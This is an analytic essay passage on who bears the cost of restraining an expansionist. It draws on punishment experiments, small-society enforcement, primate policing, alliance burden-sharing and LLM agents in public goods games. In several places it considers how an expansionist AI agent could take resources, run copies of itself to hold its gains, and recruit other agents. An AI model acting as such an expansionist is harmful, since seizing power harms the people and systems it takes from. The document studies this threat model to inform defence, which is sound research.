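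That comparison rests on only 46 people, so it could miss a real difference. A second study with 272 new participants gave similar results. When each token spent on punishment destroyed three of the target's, 71% of free-riders and 60% of conditional cooperators punished. When it destroyed only one, so that punishing could not narrow the gap between the two players, 39% of free-riders and 29% of conditional cooperators punished. None of these differences between free-riders and conditional cooperators was statistically significant, but the free-riders punished at least as often in each case.

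An agent's record of contributing may therefore poorly predict whether it will help with enforcement. But this result may depend on anger, which rose in both groups of students as the other person's contribution fell further below their own. Angrier students spent more on punishment. Weber and colleagues suggest that nobody likes being exploited, including people who are willing to exploit others. An agent that weighs only its own gains and losses would not feel this anger and would have no reason to punish in a single-round game.

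Many people avoid punishing altogether. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States play six short games online. In most of them, another player could steal 20 pence from the participant, who could then pay 10 pence to destroy some of that player's money, usually 30 pence. Unlike the victims in Zurich, the participants could not recover what they had lost. The most common strategy was never to punish, and 42% of the British participants and 45% of the Americans followed it.

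The researchers designed the games so that different motives would produce different patterns of choices. About 6% to 7% of participants punished only when it kept them from ending up with less than the thief, and a similar share punished only when it made everyone's payoffs more equal. Only about 2% fitted the patterns for deterring thieves or enforcing a norm against theft. Each game was played just once, so participants had little reason to punish as a deterrent, and these figures may understate how much people care about deterrence. Also, 38% of participants doubted that their choices affected anyone's real earnings.

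If concern about inequality drives much of this punishment, the punishment may not carry over to satiable agents. A threshold agent that has everything it needs is no worse off when another agent has much more.

Claessens and colleagues found that people who cared more about others' payoffs were more likely never to punish, so concern for others is not a reliable sign that someone will punish. When such people did punish, they tended to do so to make payoffs more equal. People who scored high on honesty and humility, or on openness to experience, were also more likely never to punish. Extraverts, religious people and political conservatives were more likely to punish at least sometimes. These effects were small to medium, and age and gender did not predict which strategy people used.

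None of these games lets a thief grow more dangerous, and in the stealing game the thief cannot retaliate. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, ran a field experiment on how people react to strangers who break a norm. People did not punish serious violations more than minor ones, whether by confronting the violator or by withholding help. They also worried more about retaliation when the violation was worse. If satisfied agents behaved the same way, they would be no more willing to confront an expansionist after it had taken half their holdings than after its first small theft.

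## Who enforces in communities without police

Many small communities have no police or courts, so their members have to deal with thieves, bullies and deserters themselves. They risk injury, a feud or the loss of a friend, far more than the few cents students gave up in the stealing game. Field researchers have recorded who takes these risks and what they have at stake, and others have studied the same questions in monkeys and apes. The table sorts the main cases by who acts.

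| Community | Offence | Who acts | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkana herders, Kenya | Cowardice on a raid | The coward's age-mates, together | Shared duty |
| Egalitarian hunter-gatherers | Trying to dominate the others | The rest of the group | Shared duty |
| Captive pigtailed macaques | Fighting within the group | A few powerful animals | Strong enforcers |
| Mentawai farmers, Indonesia | Theft, adultery and other private wrongs | The victim and close relatives | Action by the victim only |
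| Mentawai farmers, about one offence in six | The same | Nobody obtains a payment | No enforcement |

No case quite matches the second half of step 5, in which the agent with the most at stake bears the whole burden. The macaques that enforce come closest, but they seem to act because they are strong, and it is unclear whether they have more at stake than the other macaques.

### Age-mates among the Turkana

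The Turkana are a people of about a million in northern Kenya, with no central authority. Sometimes a few hundred of their men set out together to raid a neighbouring people's cattle. Each man has about a 1% chance of dying on a raid. A man who hides during the fighting or turns back early avoids most of that risk and still benefits from what the others achieve.

Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, examined 88 recent raids and concluded that punishing free-riders helps to keep the other warriors fighting, even though most of them are neither relatives nor everyday companions. The evidence comes from interviews with herders visiting a border town, where the researchers worked because the surrounding settlements faced a high risk of raids (*Supporting Information*).

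The punishers are the coward's age-mates, a close-knit group of men born within four to seven years of one another. They may beat him, or fine him by making him slaughter an animal for them. The group shares the risk that he will fight back, rather than leaving the job to the strongest or richest man.

That doesn't explain why any one of them joins in. To find out, Mathew told Turkana adults short stories about invented warriors (*How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*). In one story, Losike sees a man of his own age group endanger others by hiding. Losike tells his age-mates, and together they beat the man. In another, Etabo sees the same thing and does nothing. The listeners then said whether each warrior had done right, and whether they would help him if they met him on the way or let him marry their daughter.

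Listeners disapproved of Etabo far more than of Losike, and even more of a warrior who had a coward beaten too severely or who falsely accused a man who had fought well. Shorter stories changed one detail at a time. The statistical results in the appendix to Mathew's paper imply that a typical listener had about a 3% chance of calling the beating wrong when the coward's age-mates carried it out together. That chance hardly changed if the man who gathered the age-mates had not been on the raid. It rose to 53% if another age group stepped in after the coward's own had refused, and to 89% if one man acted alone without consulting the others.

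These attitudes are almost the opposite of what step 5 predicts. A Turkana man's neighbours would think he was wrong to do all the enforcing himself, however much he had at stake. Mathew infers that the Turkana punish collectively to make the punishment legitimate, not merely because it is safer.

Punishing a coward has a drawback even when the risk is shared, because the listeners thought he would be more likely to help a warrior in need if that warrior had spared him. But they barely objected when the punishers gained something, such as the meat of the slaughtered animal. Through a fine of this kind, the offender compensates the punishers for part of the burden of enforcement. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins*, a 2026 philosophy paper, discusses the Turkana when considering how third parties might organise punishment while sharing little or none of that burden.

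Disapproval of men like Etabo may keep second-order free-riding down, but Mathew found no reported case of anyone directly sanctioning a man for failing to punish. Perhaps few men shirk this duty openly enough to be caught. Or milder consequences, such as a worse reputation, may be enough, since joining a beating is much less dangerous than joining a raid. The stories show what people think of a man who doesn't punish cowardice, but not whether that opinion changes what real men do.

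A published reply to Mathew and Boyd argues that self-interest explains the punishment more simply. On this view, Turkana men punish those who endanger them, benefit from doing so, and go raiding to acquire cattle and status. This may well be right, since even an age-mate who missed one raid might have to fight beside the coward on the next. But it does little to support step 5, because if many men have similar stakes in punishing a coward, each has a self-interested reason to let the others do it. Agreed rules about whose job it is to punish would explain why they act together anyway.

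A coward is also much easier to punish than an expansionist, since he faces his whole age group alone. The system that punishes him can support expansion as well as restrain it, because it helps the Turkana raise large forces to take other people's animals.

### Holding down the strong

Stopping someone who wants to dominate the group is closer to restraining an expansionist. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied small societies in which no one dominates. He argued that their members are as competitive as other people, but stay roughly equal because they combine to hold down anyone who tries to rise above them. Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* describes mobilising this combined power as a significant public good, so people should be tempted to free-ride on it, as on any other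 public good.

Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, show how a coalition against a dominator could form among entirely selfish individuals. Their simulated people want to dominate and resent being dominated, so everyone under a dominator has a stake in removing him. As their capacity for language grows, gossip lets them join forces against him. Past a certain point, a coalition of the whole population suddenly becomes dominant.

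Gavrilets (2012), in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, argues that a bystander also has reason to intervene because a bully's gain is the bystander's relative loss.

1. The members of a group differ in strength. Each finds resources from time to time, and another member, the bully, may then try to take them.
2. The owner and the bully each decide whether to fight, based on an imperfect estimate of who is stronger.
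3. A third member watches and may join the owner's side.
4. Two allies fight with their average strength multiplied by 2^α, where α measures how well they combine.
5. Members with more resources have more offspring, which inherit their parents' readiness to fight as bully, owner or helper, with occasional mutations.

The helper gets none of the disputed resources and may get hurt, so helping never pays directly. The benefit comes from the way members compete to reproduce. If a member holds R units, its share of the next generation is

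R^β ÷ (the sum of R^β over the whole group)

where β sets how strongly success depends on being ahead of the others. Suppose three members hold 1 unit each and β is 2. Each has a third of the offspring. If the bully takes the victim's unit, the holdings become 2, 0 and 1, and their squares are 4, 0 and 1. The bystander's share falls from a third to a fifth, although nobody has touched its unit. That is why Gavrilets could tell Science Illustrated, in *Are we hardwired to cooperate or bully?*, that there is "a selfish reason for people to help the weak".

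The victim still has much more at stake than the bystander, because the victim's share falls to zero. The bystander's stake also shrinks as the group grows. In a group of ten with 1 unit each, the same theft lowers a bystander's share only from 10% to 8.3%.

Gavrilets ran simulations to see whether such a small benefit could outweigh the risk of injury. Helping evolved only when α was about 3 or more. At α = 3, two allies fight with eight times their average strength. Small groups, steep hierarchies and reliable judgements of strength also favoured helping. Where it evolved, bullying fell dramatically but never disappeared. The helpers did not have to be related to the victims or expect a favour or a better reputation in return.

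The model avoids the volunteer's dilemma by giving each dispute exactly one bystander, who cannot leave the job to anyone else. (Gavrilets expects the effect to be stronger with several helpers, which would be true if they fought together instead of waiting.)

Its assumption about stakes fits satiable agents even less well, since a threshold agent does not compete for a share at all. With β above 1, each further unit also adds more to R^β than the one before. If β were one half, each would add less, and the bystander in the group of three would gain from the theft, with its share rising from 33% to 41%.

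A satiable agent could have a reason to help a neighbour who has been robbed, because the robber may rob it next. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* argues from laboratory results that this is why people punish those who mistreat strangers.

Individuals can restrain the strong without fighting them. In *Gains to cooperation drive the evolution of egalitarianism* (2021), agents called "levellers" respond to aggression by refusing to cooperate with the aggressor afterwards. This strategy can last if cooperation is worth much more than the gains from aggression. *Avoiding the bullies* (2021) models a simpler response: individuals choose other partners, which isolates bullies without any agreement or communication. Each individual does this for its own protection, so isolating bullies doesn't depend on a duty that some could shirk.

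Both methods rely on the aggressor needing something from the others. An expansionist that buys computing power or sells services could lose a great deal if nobody would deal with it, but one that can take what it wants would lose little.

### Policing by the powerful

Some animals intervene in fights between others without taking sides, which biologists call policing. Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), in *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, watched 84 captive pigtailed macaques for 156 hours. They counted 447 policing interventions by adults and older adolescents. An animal might walk up to a fight, stand between the opponents or threaten both at once. About 42% of these interventions worked.

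Policing fights was fairly safe. Animals that policed met with aggression 37 times, in about 8% of cases, compared with 14% for animals that took one side. Three of the four adult males and the highest-ranking female did most of the policing that was effective and drew little aggression, averaging about 35 successful interventions each. Weaker animals tended to be less effective and to get a rougher response.

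The researchers measured a macaque's power by how often others silently bared their teeth at it, which signals submission, and by how evenly these signals came from the whole group. A few animals received far more signals than the rest. The others had already accepted that these animals would win, so these animals could often end a fight just by approaching.

Policing therefore demanded little of the powerful macaques, but their stake in it is less clear. On average, 98.5% of the fights they policed were between animals unrelated to them, and the whole group shared the benefits of peace. They resemble the strong victims in the Zurich experiments, who had lower enforcement costs than the other victims but no greater losses.

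In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) removed the three policing males from a macaque group for ten hours on randomly chosen days, roughly every two weeks. The remaining macaques had fewer grooming and play partners and kept more to their own cliques. Aggression increased, and opponents made up less often. Removing a low-ranking female for comparison did not have these effects.

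No other macaque took over the policing while the males were away. That fits step 5 well, since enforcement came either from the few best placed to supply it or from no one. But the others may have been unable to replace them, since weak animals were much less effective at policing. Ten hours is also a short time for a successor to emerge, and the males remained partly within sight and hearing of the group.

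Chimpanzees show a similar pattern. In the main group studied in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, only high-ranking adult males policed. They intervened more often in fights involving more than two animals, and policing was especially common while the group was unstable. The paper suggests that the males were protecting the group's stability, since their interventions did not fit the idea that they were holding down rivals or winning favour with females.

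Flack and colleagues suggest that policing may arise only where power is very unequal. If so, nine agents should not expect one of them to become the police unless their power is very unequal, and then the one doing the policing might itself be a threat. Gavrilets points out that among animals the punishers are the bullies. A powerful macaque stops others from fighting, but these studies don't show any others stopping the powerful macaque. This kind of enforcement offers no protection if the strongest agent is the expansionist.

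Human raiding sometimes depends on a few people too. *When cooperation begets cooperation* compares societies in which men choose whether to join a raid and the whole group benefits if raiding deters its enemies. Of 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60% had done so once, and a small group had taken part in more than ten each. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, two men joined or provoked the vast majority of raids, until their enemies killed them in revenge.

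Such men provide much more deterrence than their neighbours, but they win status and goods that they need not share, so they are weak evidence that the largest stakeholder provides deterrence for everyone. The Waorani case also shows how dangerous it can be to become known as the one who fights.

### Victims, relatives and mediators

The Mentawai live by farming, foraging and raising pigs on islands off the west coast of Sumatra. Singh and Garfield collected 444 cases of wrongdoing there for *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice* (2022), mainly by interviewing 95 people, and kept the 302 they considered reliable. Most cases were private matters such as pig theft or adultery. The usual remedy is a payment called *tulou*, which by custom is worth about twice what the victim lost.

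In all 249 cases that ended in payment, the demand came from the victim, the victim's spouse or close relatives on the father's side, never from an outsider. In four cases the offender refused to pay, and the victim or immediate family seized the offender's property. The researchers also found no case of people shunning an offender who would not pay or a victim who let the matter drop, although they acknowledge that such reactions are hard to detect.

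About 17% of offences led to no payment. Payment was less likely when both parties belonged to the same clan, where people have other reasons to stay on good terms. Singh and Garfield therefore suggest that the payments serve mainly to repair the relationship between the two parties, and less to uphold a rule for everyone.

Outsiders do help, but as mediators. About half of the disputes with adequate records involved a mediator, usually an elder or a shaman, and most mediators came from neither party's clan. In one case, a deer trap killed the only cow in the area. The cow owner's family demanded two cows, a chainsaw and much else. Two local officials led a two-and-a-half-hour discussion, and the family settled for one cow along with pigs, trees and other goods.

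Mediation places a light burden on the mediator. He does not have to force anyone to do anything, and the victim may pay him for his trouble, for example with a durian tree. The victim, who has the most at stake, is then buying a private service, so other people have little to free-ride on.

Singh and Garfield report that Glowacki and von Rueden found in 2015 that leaders mediated conflicts in two other small societies, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Nyangatom of Ethiopia. Among the Nyangatom, the need to settle conflicts seems to have helped turn leadership into a formal role. Polly Wiessner also found that among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, people outside a dispute took part in many ways, including helping with compensation, but seldom punished anyone.

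A more recent field study had similar findings. Garfield and Glowacki (2023), in *Interpersonal conflicts and third-party mediation in a pastoralist society*, recorded 160 conflicts among the Hamar, who herd and farm in southwest Ethiopia. Third parties mediated in 53% of them, close to the figures for the Mentawai and the Tsimane, and mediated conflicts were more likely to be resolved. For serious offences, Hamar elders go further than Mentawai mediators. They may jointly require an offender to give a cow to the victim's family or the community, or to slaughter a goat for everyone.

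Singh and Garfield suggest that the Mentawai and the Turkana differ because the offences studied differ in how widely they do harm. A coward weakens a defence that everyone relies on, whereas a pig thief harms one household. They think the Mentawai might also punish as a group if they fought large wars together.

One of their cases supports this. People living upriver harvested rattan in a stretch of forest shared by at least five clans, and the clans demanded payment together. They were all victims of the same act, so none of them could treat it as someone else's quarrel. Satisfied agents with separate holdings are more like the owners of separate pigs. An expansionist that robbed all nine at once might unite them, while one that robbed them one at a time might face only its latest victim.

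## Who pays to hold back an expansionist state

Germany took on one victim at a time, annexing Austria in March 1938, taking the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia that autumn and occupying the rest of the Czech lands the following March. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to stop it, but each had reason to hope that one of the others would. No higher authority polices states, and some are content with what they hold while others want more. Their wars and alliances are therefore the closest large-scale human parallel to satisfied agents facing an expansionist.

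### Balancing, buck-passing and joining in

A state balances when it builds up its own forces or joins an alliance to resist another state that threatens to dominate. It passes the buck when it leaves this to other states. Scholars of international relations have traditionally expected states to balance. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, points out that politicians and generals have more often expected states to side with whoever seems likely to win.

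Kenneth Waltz, whose 1979 version of balance-of-power theory became the standard one, thought that states in a world of several great powers are prone to two opposite mistakes. They may pass the buck, each leaving others to resist an expansionist state until it is too late. Or they may bind themselves so tightly to reckless allies that one state's quarrel drags all of them into war, which scholars call chain-ganging. Waltz did not expect either mistake when there are only two great powers because, as E-International Relations explains, such powers do not need allies to be secure.

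Waltz's theory could not predict whether states would make the mistake of rushing into an ally's war or of leaving others to fight it. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argued that the choice depends on whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. If attack seems stronger, each state has to join in at once, because an ally could fall within weeks and leave it to fight alone. Standing aside looks safe when defence seems stronger, because a threatened neighbour should be able to hold out and wear the attacker down.

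*Chain gangs and passed bucks* examines Europe before the two world wars. Before 1914, leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, and they went to war together. In the 1930s they expected another trench war, and each hoped that others would do the early fighting. Both expectations were wrong, since defenders held their lines for most of the First World War and France fell in six weeks in 1940.

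Free-riding is less of a problem when agents can defend themselves with few resources. The 1930s show the danger of wrongly believing that they can. A state that discovers its mistake when a neighbour collapses has lost an ally and faces a stronger enemy.

Schweller complained that theorists had concentrated on satisfied states and forgotten the ones that want more. He classified states by how much they would sacrifice to keep what they have and how much to gain more. "Lions" sacrifice a lot to protect their possessions, while "lambs" sacrifice little for any purpose. "Wolves" will risk everything to expand, and "jackals" follow the wolves for a share of the gains. Italy behaved like a jackal in June 1940, when it declared war on a collapsing France.

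Lions and lambs can both be satisfied, so we can't infer much about whether a state will resist from the fact that it is content. The nine agents also face the danger that an expansionist might recruit some of them as jackals by offering a share of what it takes from the rest. A threshold agent with a surplus has no use for a share, but one below its satiation point could be tempted. It may be below that point because the expansionist has already robbed it.

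### Olson and Zeckhauser on NATO

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of North American and European states, founded in 1949 to deter the Soviet Union. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why the United States devoted a larger share of its income to defence than its European allies did. One might have expected the Europeans to devote the larger share, since they were nearer the front line and less able to defend themselves alone.

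In their model, each country weighs defence against everything else it could buy. Its allies' forces also protect it, which has the same effect as extra income. The country normally spends part of this gain on other things, so it buys less defence than it would alone.

Olson and Zeckhauser showed why large members pay more than their share by imagining two countries with the same tastes and income per person. Big Atlantis has twice the population of Little Atlantis. Suppose it also supplies twice as much defence, its proportional share. The total protects both countries, and one more unit would cost either country the same, but it would be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it would protect twice as many people there. So either Big Atlantis wants to add more or Little Atlantis wants to cut back, and Big Atlantis ends up supplying more than two-thirds of the total.

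Signing a treaty further weakens the large member's bargaining position, because that member gives up its strongest threat, to leave the small members undefended. It also has less to gain from hard bargaining than a small member does, since it can win at most a small country's contribution, while the small country could win a large one's.

The model allows an exception in all-out war or extreme insecurity, when a country may put its whole windfall into more defence. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces arrived in growing numbers. Countries also contribute more when their forces serve their own purposes. Allies who distrust one another may therefore be better armed against a common enemy, since each also arms against the others.

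Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on the 14 NATO members that had armed forces in 1964. They ranked these countries by the size of their economies and by the share of national income they spent on defence, which ran from 9.0% in the United States to 1.7% in Luxembourg. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A correlation that high would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

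The largest exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest burden, at 7.7%. The model can explain this, because Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola for reasons unrelated to NATO. Without Portugal, the correlation would have been about 0.73.

The test is weak because large countries might spend more on defence even without allies to free-ride on them, and more data from NATO cannot rule this out. Oneal and Whatley (1996), in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953--88*, note that most studies of NATO and its Soviet-led rival, the Warsaw Pact, found a link between a country's size and its defence burden, but researchers had rarely checked for the same link among states outside alliances.

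### Large members and near ones

Economists soon relaxed the assumption that all military spending is a public good. An American nuclear missile may deter attacks on every NATO member, but a tank battalion mostly protects the place where it is stationed. Todd Sandler and John Forbes argued in 1980 that the tendency of large members to carry a disproportionate burden faded after 1967, when NATO began to rely less on the threat of nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces. Small members could then get less of the protection they wanted from other members' forces.

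Repeating the 1966 test with figures from NATO's annual report for 2025 gives a correlation between the size of a member's economy and its defence burden of 0.29 in 2014 and almost exactly zero in 2025. The table shows the simple average for each group of members, including countries that joined after 2014.

| Members | Defence spending in 2014, % of GDP | Defence spending in 2025, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
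| United States | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Next six largest economies | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Six members bordering Russia | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| The other 18 with armed forces | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The United States still pays disproportionately. In 2025 it accounted for 52% of the allies' combined output and 60% of their military spending. The gap was much wider in 2014, when it accounted for about half of the output and 73% of the spending. These figures overstate what it spends on protecting Europe, because American forces also have commitments in Asia and elsewhere. The other large members (Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada and Spain) no longer pay disproportionately. On average, they spend a slightly smaller share of their output than the smaller members that don't border Russia.

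Proximity to Russia explains much of the variation in defence spending that size does not. In 2014, Poland, Norway, Finland and the three Baltic states already bordered Russia but spent about the same share of output on defence as NATO's large members. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they raised their spending far more steeply than the large members did. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from an Estonian research centre, reports NATO's July estimates for 2026 as 5.33% of output for Lithuania, 5.11% for Estonia, 4.92% for Latvia and 4.68% for Poland.

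Olson and Zeckhauser expected a country on the enemy's border to value defence more. In their theory, a "large" member is one that places a high absolute value on defence, for whatever reason, and national income was only a stand-in for that value. But Lithuania's defence spending is hard to explain with their model. Its economy is less than a three-hundredth the size of America's, so if defence were a pure public good, Lithuania could add almost nothing useful to what the United States already supplies.

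Lithuania's spending makes more sense if its own forces mainly protect Lithuania, or if it doubts that its allies would arrive in time. A country that expects no help has nobody to free-ride on. Lithuania may also be insecure enough to fall under the exception for wartime. Spending figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but all of them imply that agents close to an expansionist will spend a lot to restrain it even when a much richer agent is already doing so.

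Political pressure also affects spending. In 2014 NATO members set a guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence. At a summit in The Hague in 2025 they agreed on 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related needs such as protecting infrastructure (NATO, 2026). CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports that Spain obtained an exemption, and that spending by Canada and the European allies grew by an estimated 54% in real terms between 2022 and 2025.

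The March report listed five members at exactly 2.00%, which suggests that they were aiming for the guideline rather than responding to their own sense of danger. A later revision replaced planned spending with actual spending, and Albania, one of the five, fell to 1.48%. ICDS reports that the same revision lowered Czechia to 1.86% and Slovenia to 1.57%. (With these three corrections, the correlation between size and burden is still only about 0.05.) It can therefore take months to discover which members have underspent, even in an alliance that publishes their spending every year.

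### The bill for the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States quickly sent troops to Saudi Arabia, which looked like the next target, and early in 1991 it led a coalition that drove the Iraqis out of Kuwait. Within a month of the invasion, it had begun asking its allies for money. Gulf News' *War, post-war scenarios may cost about $200b* says this round of diplomacy became known as "Operation Tin Cup".

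Most of the soldiers in the Gulf War coalition were American. Press counts collected in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Allied Participation* give 450,000 Americans in a final total of about 720,000, which includes 100,000 Turkish troops on Turkey's border with Iraq. Saudi Arabia provided 45,000, Britain 35,000 and Syria 20,000. Congress's auditor told lawmakers that allies' contributions ranged from combat to medical staff and chemical weapons detection equipment (GAO 1991).

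Most of the money came from other countries. The table shows the pledges and receipts at the start of March 1991, just after the fighting stopped (Los Angeles Times, *Paying the Costs*), and the final payments (MEES, *Allied Contributions to the US War Effort Total $53.7bn*, 1992).

| Contributor | Pledged by March 1991, $bn | Received by March 1991, $bn | Received by May 1992, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
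| Saudi Arabia | 16.8 | 6.0 | 16.8 |
| Kuwait | 16.0 | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| Japan | 10.7 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Germany | 6.6 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

By the Pentagon's final count, allies contributed $53.7 billion in cash and services. That was 88% of the $61 billion total and left $7.3 billion for the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars and Recent U.S. Overseas Military Operations* puts the net cost to American taxpayers lower, at $4.7 billion, or 7.7% of the total, because it also leaves out costs that the Pentagon absorbed.

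Some disputed the total. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Putting a Price Tag on War Proves to Be a Battle*, the Congressional Budget Office put the cost at $40 billion, which would mean the United States made a profit. Lawrence Korb, a former Pentagon official, accused the department of trying to use the allies' money to offset budget cuts ordered by Congress. All these figures cover only the extra costs of the war, not the cost of building and maintaining American forces over the previous decades. No payment could make up for the casualties.

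Step 5 predicts that one agent will bear the whole burden because it has the most at stake. In this case the states with the most at stake could not restrain the expansionist themselves. Kuwait was under occupation and Saudi Arabia's army was too small, but together they paid more than half of the $61 billion. The United States had less at stake but was far better able to act. No single agent needed both the motive and the means, because the states with more at stake could help pay for one that was able to act.

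The United States took a risk by acting first, since it had received only 28% of the pledges when the fighting ended. Its allies already had what they wanted and could have stopped paying. Yet by mid-November 1991 they had paid 94% of what they had promised, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991). They had good reason to maintain good relations with the United States, because Iraq's government had survived the war and Kuwait and Saudi Arabia still needed protection, while Japan and Germany depended on American forces for their own defence. An agent that removed an expansionist for good might be less likely to receive the contributions it had been promised.

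Aid to countries whose economies had suffered in the crisis supports this reading. The European Commission and 24 countries promised them $16.2 billion, and had paid about 65% of it by October 1991. The donors did not rely on these countries' armies, though the comparison is rough because economic aid often moves slowly.

This arrangement also required an enforcer that had a use for the money, which a threshold agent with a surplus would not have.

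### How often balancing has failed

The usual evidence that balancing works comes from European history, where coalitions eventually defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and eight colleagues studied eight cases, mainly from outside modern Europe. The cases span more than 2,000 years and include the rise of Assyria, the Roman conquest of the Mediterranean and the unification of China. They concluded that the record contradicts any theory that international systems tend towards balance.

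Free-riding is one proposed reason why threatened states failed to hold back an expansionist. They often waited for others to resist or made separate deals with the rising power. There were other obstacles too. Rulers who tried to copy an expansionist's military reforms could lose power at home, and it was often unclear which state was the real danger.

The Chinese case illustrates waiting. By the third century BC, six large states faced the rising state of Qin in the west. They allied against it several times, but the alliances soon fell apart, and Qin hastened their collapse with bribes and separate offers of peace. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered the six one after another. Qi, the farthest away, stood aside while the other five fell. Like a large holder that does not feel the first four thefts, it was safe for longest, but when Qin attacked it, no other state was left to help.

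In 201 BC Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome to help them against Macedon, the stronger of their neighbours. They were balancing, as balance-of-power theory expects, but against the wrong state. By 146 BC Rome had turned Macedon into a province and dominated Greece. Satisfied agents that call in a strong protector run the same risk if they can't tell whether the protector's goals are satiable.

Wohlforth and colleagues found that other forces often did more than coalitions to limit an expansionist. The expansionist might be unable to govern what it had conquered, or new powers might enter the system from outside. Neither limit is certain to apply to AI agents. An expansionist that could run many copies of itself might administer its gains much more easily than an Assyrian king did.

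Defenders of balance-of-power theory reply that it was never meant to apply everywhere. In a 2005 study of Europe since 1495, Jack Levy and William Thompson found that great powers tended to ally against the strongest land power once it held about a third or more of the great powers' military strength. In 2010 they found no such tendency against the leading sea power, which other states joined more often than they opposed. Levy and Thompson reason that large armies threaten neighbouring territory, while sea powers are more interested in markets. On this account, states ally against a strong power only if it threatens what they already hold.

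Even in Europe, coalitions could take a long time to succeed. Prussia made peace with revolutionary France in 1795 and stayed neutral for over a decade while others fought. When it went to war in 1806, Napoleon crushed its main army within weeks. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that threatened European states often tried to stay out of conflicts or joined the stronger side. Levy and Thompson's result is compatible with this, because a coalition can form while many states stay out of it. The states that fight may then lose far more than they would have by acting together at the start.

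### How far states resemble satiable agents

These coalitions usually involved only a few great powers, which could watch one another and remember who had failed to help. Thousands of AI agents might find this much harder, and each would have a smaller share of the total stake. In this respect, the history of states probably makes restraint look easier than it would be for AI agents.

States also fear that losing a war could end their existence, which can make defence worth almost any sacrifice. An AI agent has no comparable reason to resist if its task ends next week or if it doesn't mind which agent completes the task.

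Domestic politics affects states in ways that may have no close counterpart among AI agents. The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) reports that Germany has exempted defence from its constitutional limits on borrowing and plans to spend more than €200 billion a year by 2030. Britain's latest defence package leaves a funding gap, and Spain refuses to go above 2.1% of GDP. These differences reflect national debts and voters' preferences as well as the threat from Russia. Because of such domestic pressures, a government may fail to pay for restraining an expansionist even when doing so would be worthwhile for its country. An agent with a single set of goals would not face that conflict.

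Satisfied states are also seldom satiable in the strict sense. A country that is content with its borders can still use money saved on tanks to fund hospitals or cut taxes. That is why, in Olson and Zeckhauser's model, it reduces its own forces when its allies add to theirs. A threshold agent with a large surplus gains nothing from such savings, so it may be less inclined than NATO's members have been to leave defense to others. An agent with no surplus is much more like those states, because it would have to give up something it needs in order to contribute.

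## How language-model agents behave when punishing is costly

Since 2025, several teams have run experiments in which language-model agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. Most use a version of the linear public goods game that students played in the laboratory, in which each player earns the most in a single round by contributing nothing to the shared pot.

### Joining a group that punishes

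In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running on the same model played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot, which then grew by 60%. In one group, members could also spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the agent punished. Agents kept whatever they didn't spend.

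| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
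| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each gave less on average than any conventional model. Three of them often free-rode, but o3-mini at medium effort never did. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each.

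Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Rewards waste less, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. However, rewarding contributors would not weaken an expansionist.

These ratios don't show how much agents spent on sanctions, or which ones did. An agent is a second-order free-rider if it joins the group with sanctions and leaves the punishing to others, but not if it joins the other group, where it gets no benefit from the enforcement it avoids.

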